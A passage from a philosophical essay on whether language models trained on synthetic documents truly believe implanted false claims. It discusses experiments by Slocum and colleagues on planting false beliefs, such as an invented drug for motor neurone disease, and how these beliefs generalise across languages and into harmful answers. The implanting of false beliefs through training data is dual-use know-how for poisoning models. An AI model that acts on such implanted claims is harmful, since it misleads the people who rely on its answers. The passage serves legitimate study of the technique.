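Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. Without the ordinary web pages and other precautions, document-trained models brought up their implanted subjects where they were barely relevant. One model, trained on a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues also labelled every training document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A careful reader would have discounted such documents,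 but the labels barely reduced the effect of training, except on the egregious claims. Functionalists who require beliefs to arise from evidence may therefore doubt that these states are beliefs, though people also come to believe things because they hear them often.

Other results are difficult to explain as a habit of repeating certain words. Models trained only on English documents gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The effect was no weaker when questions included up to ten distracting clauses. Slocum and colleagues also varied how diverse the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. Paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. Stable answers to direct questions are therefore poor evidence of belief, because training on paraphrases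 of one account is enough to produce them.

The models may instead have learned to pretend that the implanted claims are true. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its answers. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it also gave that answer much less often than the document-trained model, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Pretence therefore can't easily explain the trained models' answers about the more plausible claims.

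A dispositionalist could accept that these states are habits and still call them beliefs, if the habits extend to enough kinds of reasoning and action. A functionalist or representationalist would want evidence that a single state produces the habits, rather than many separate ones like the entries in Ned Block's lookup table. We could test this by giving the cake model good evidence that bakers use 350°F, then asking it for the oven code and the maintenance budget without mentioning the temperature. If a single belief produces its answers, they should all change together. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of search results only on questions about the claim itself, so their experiments don't show whether the other answers would change too.
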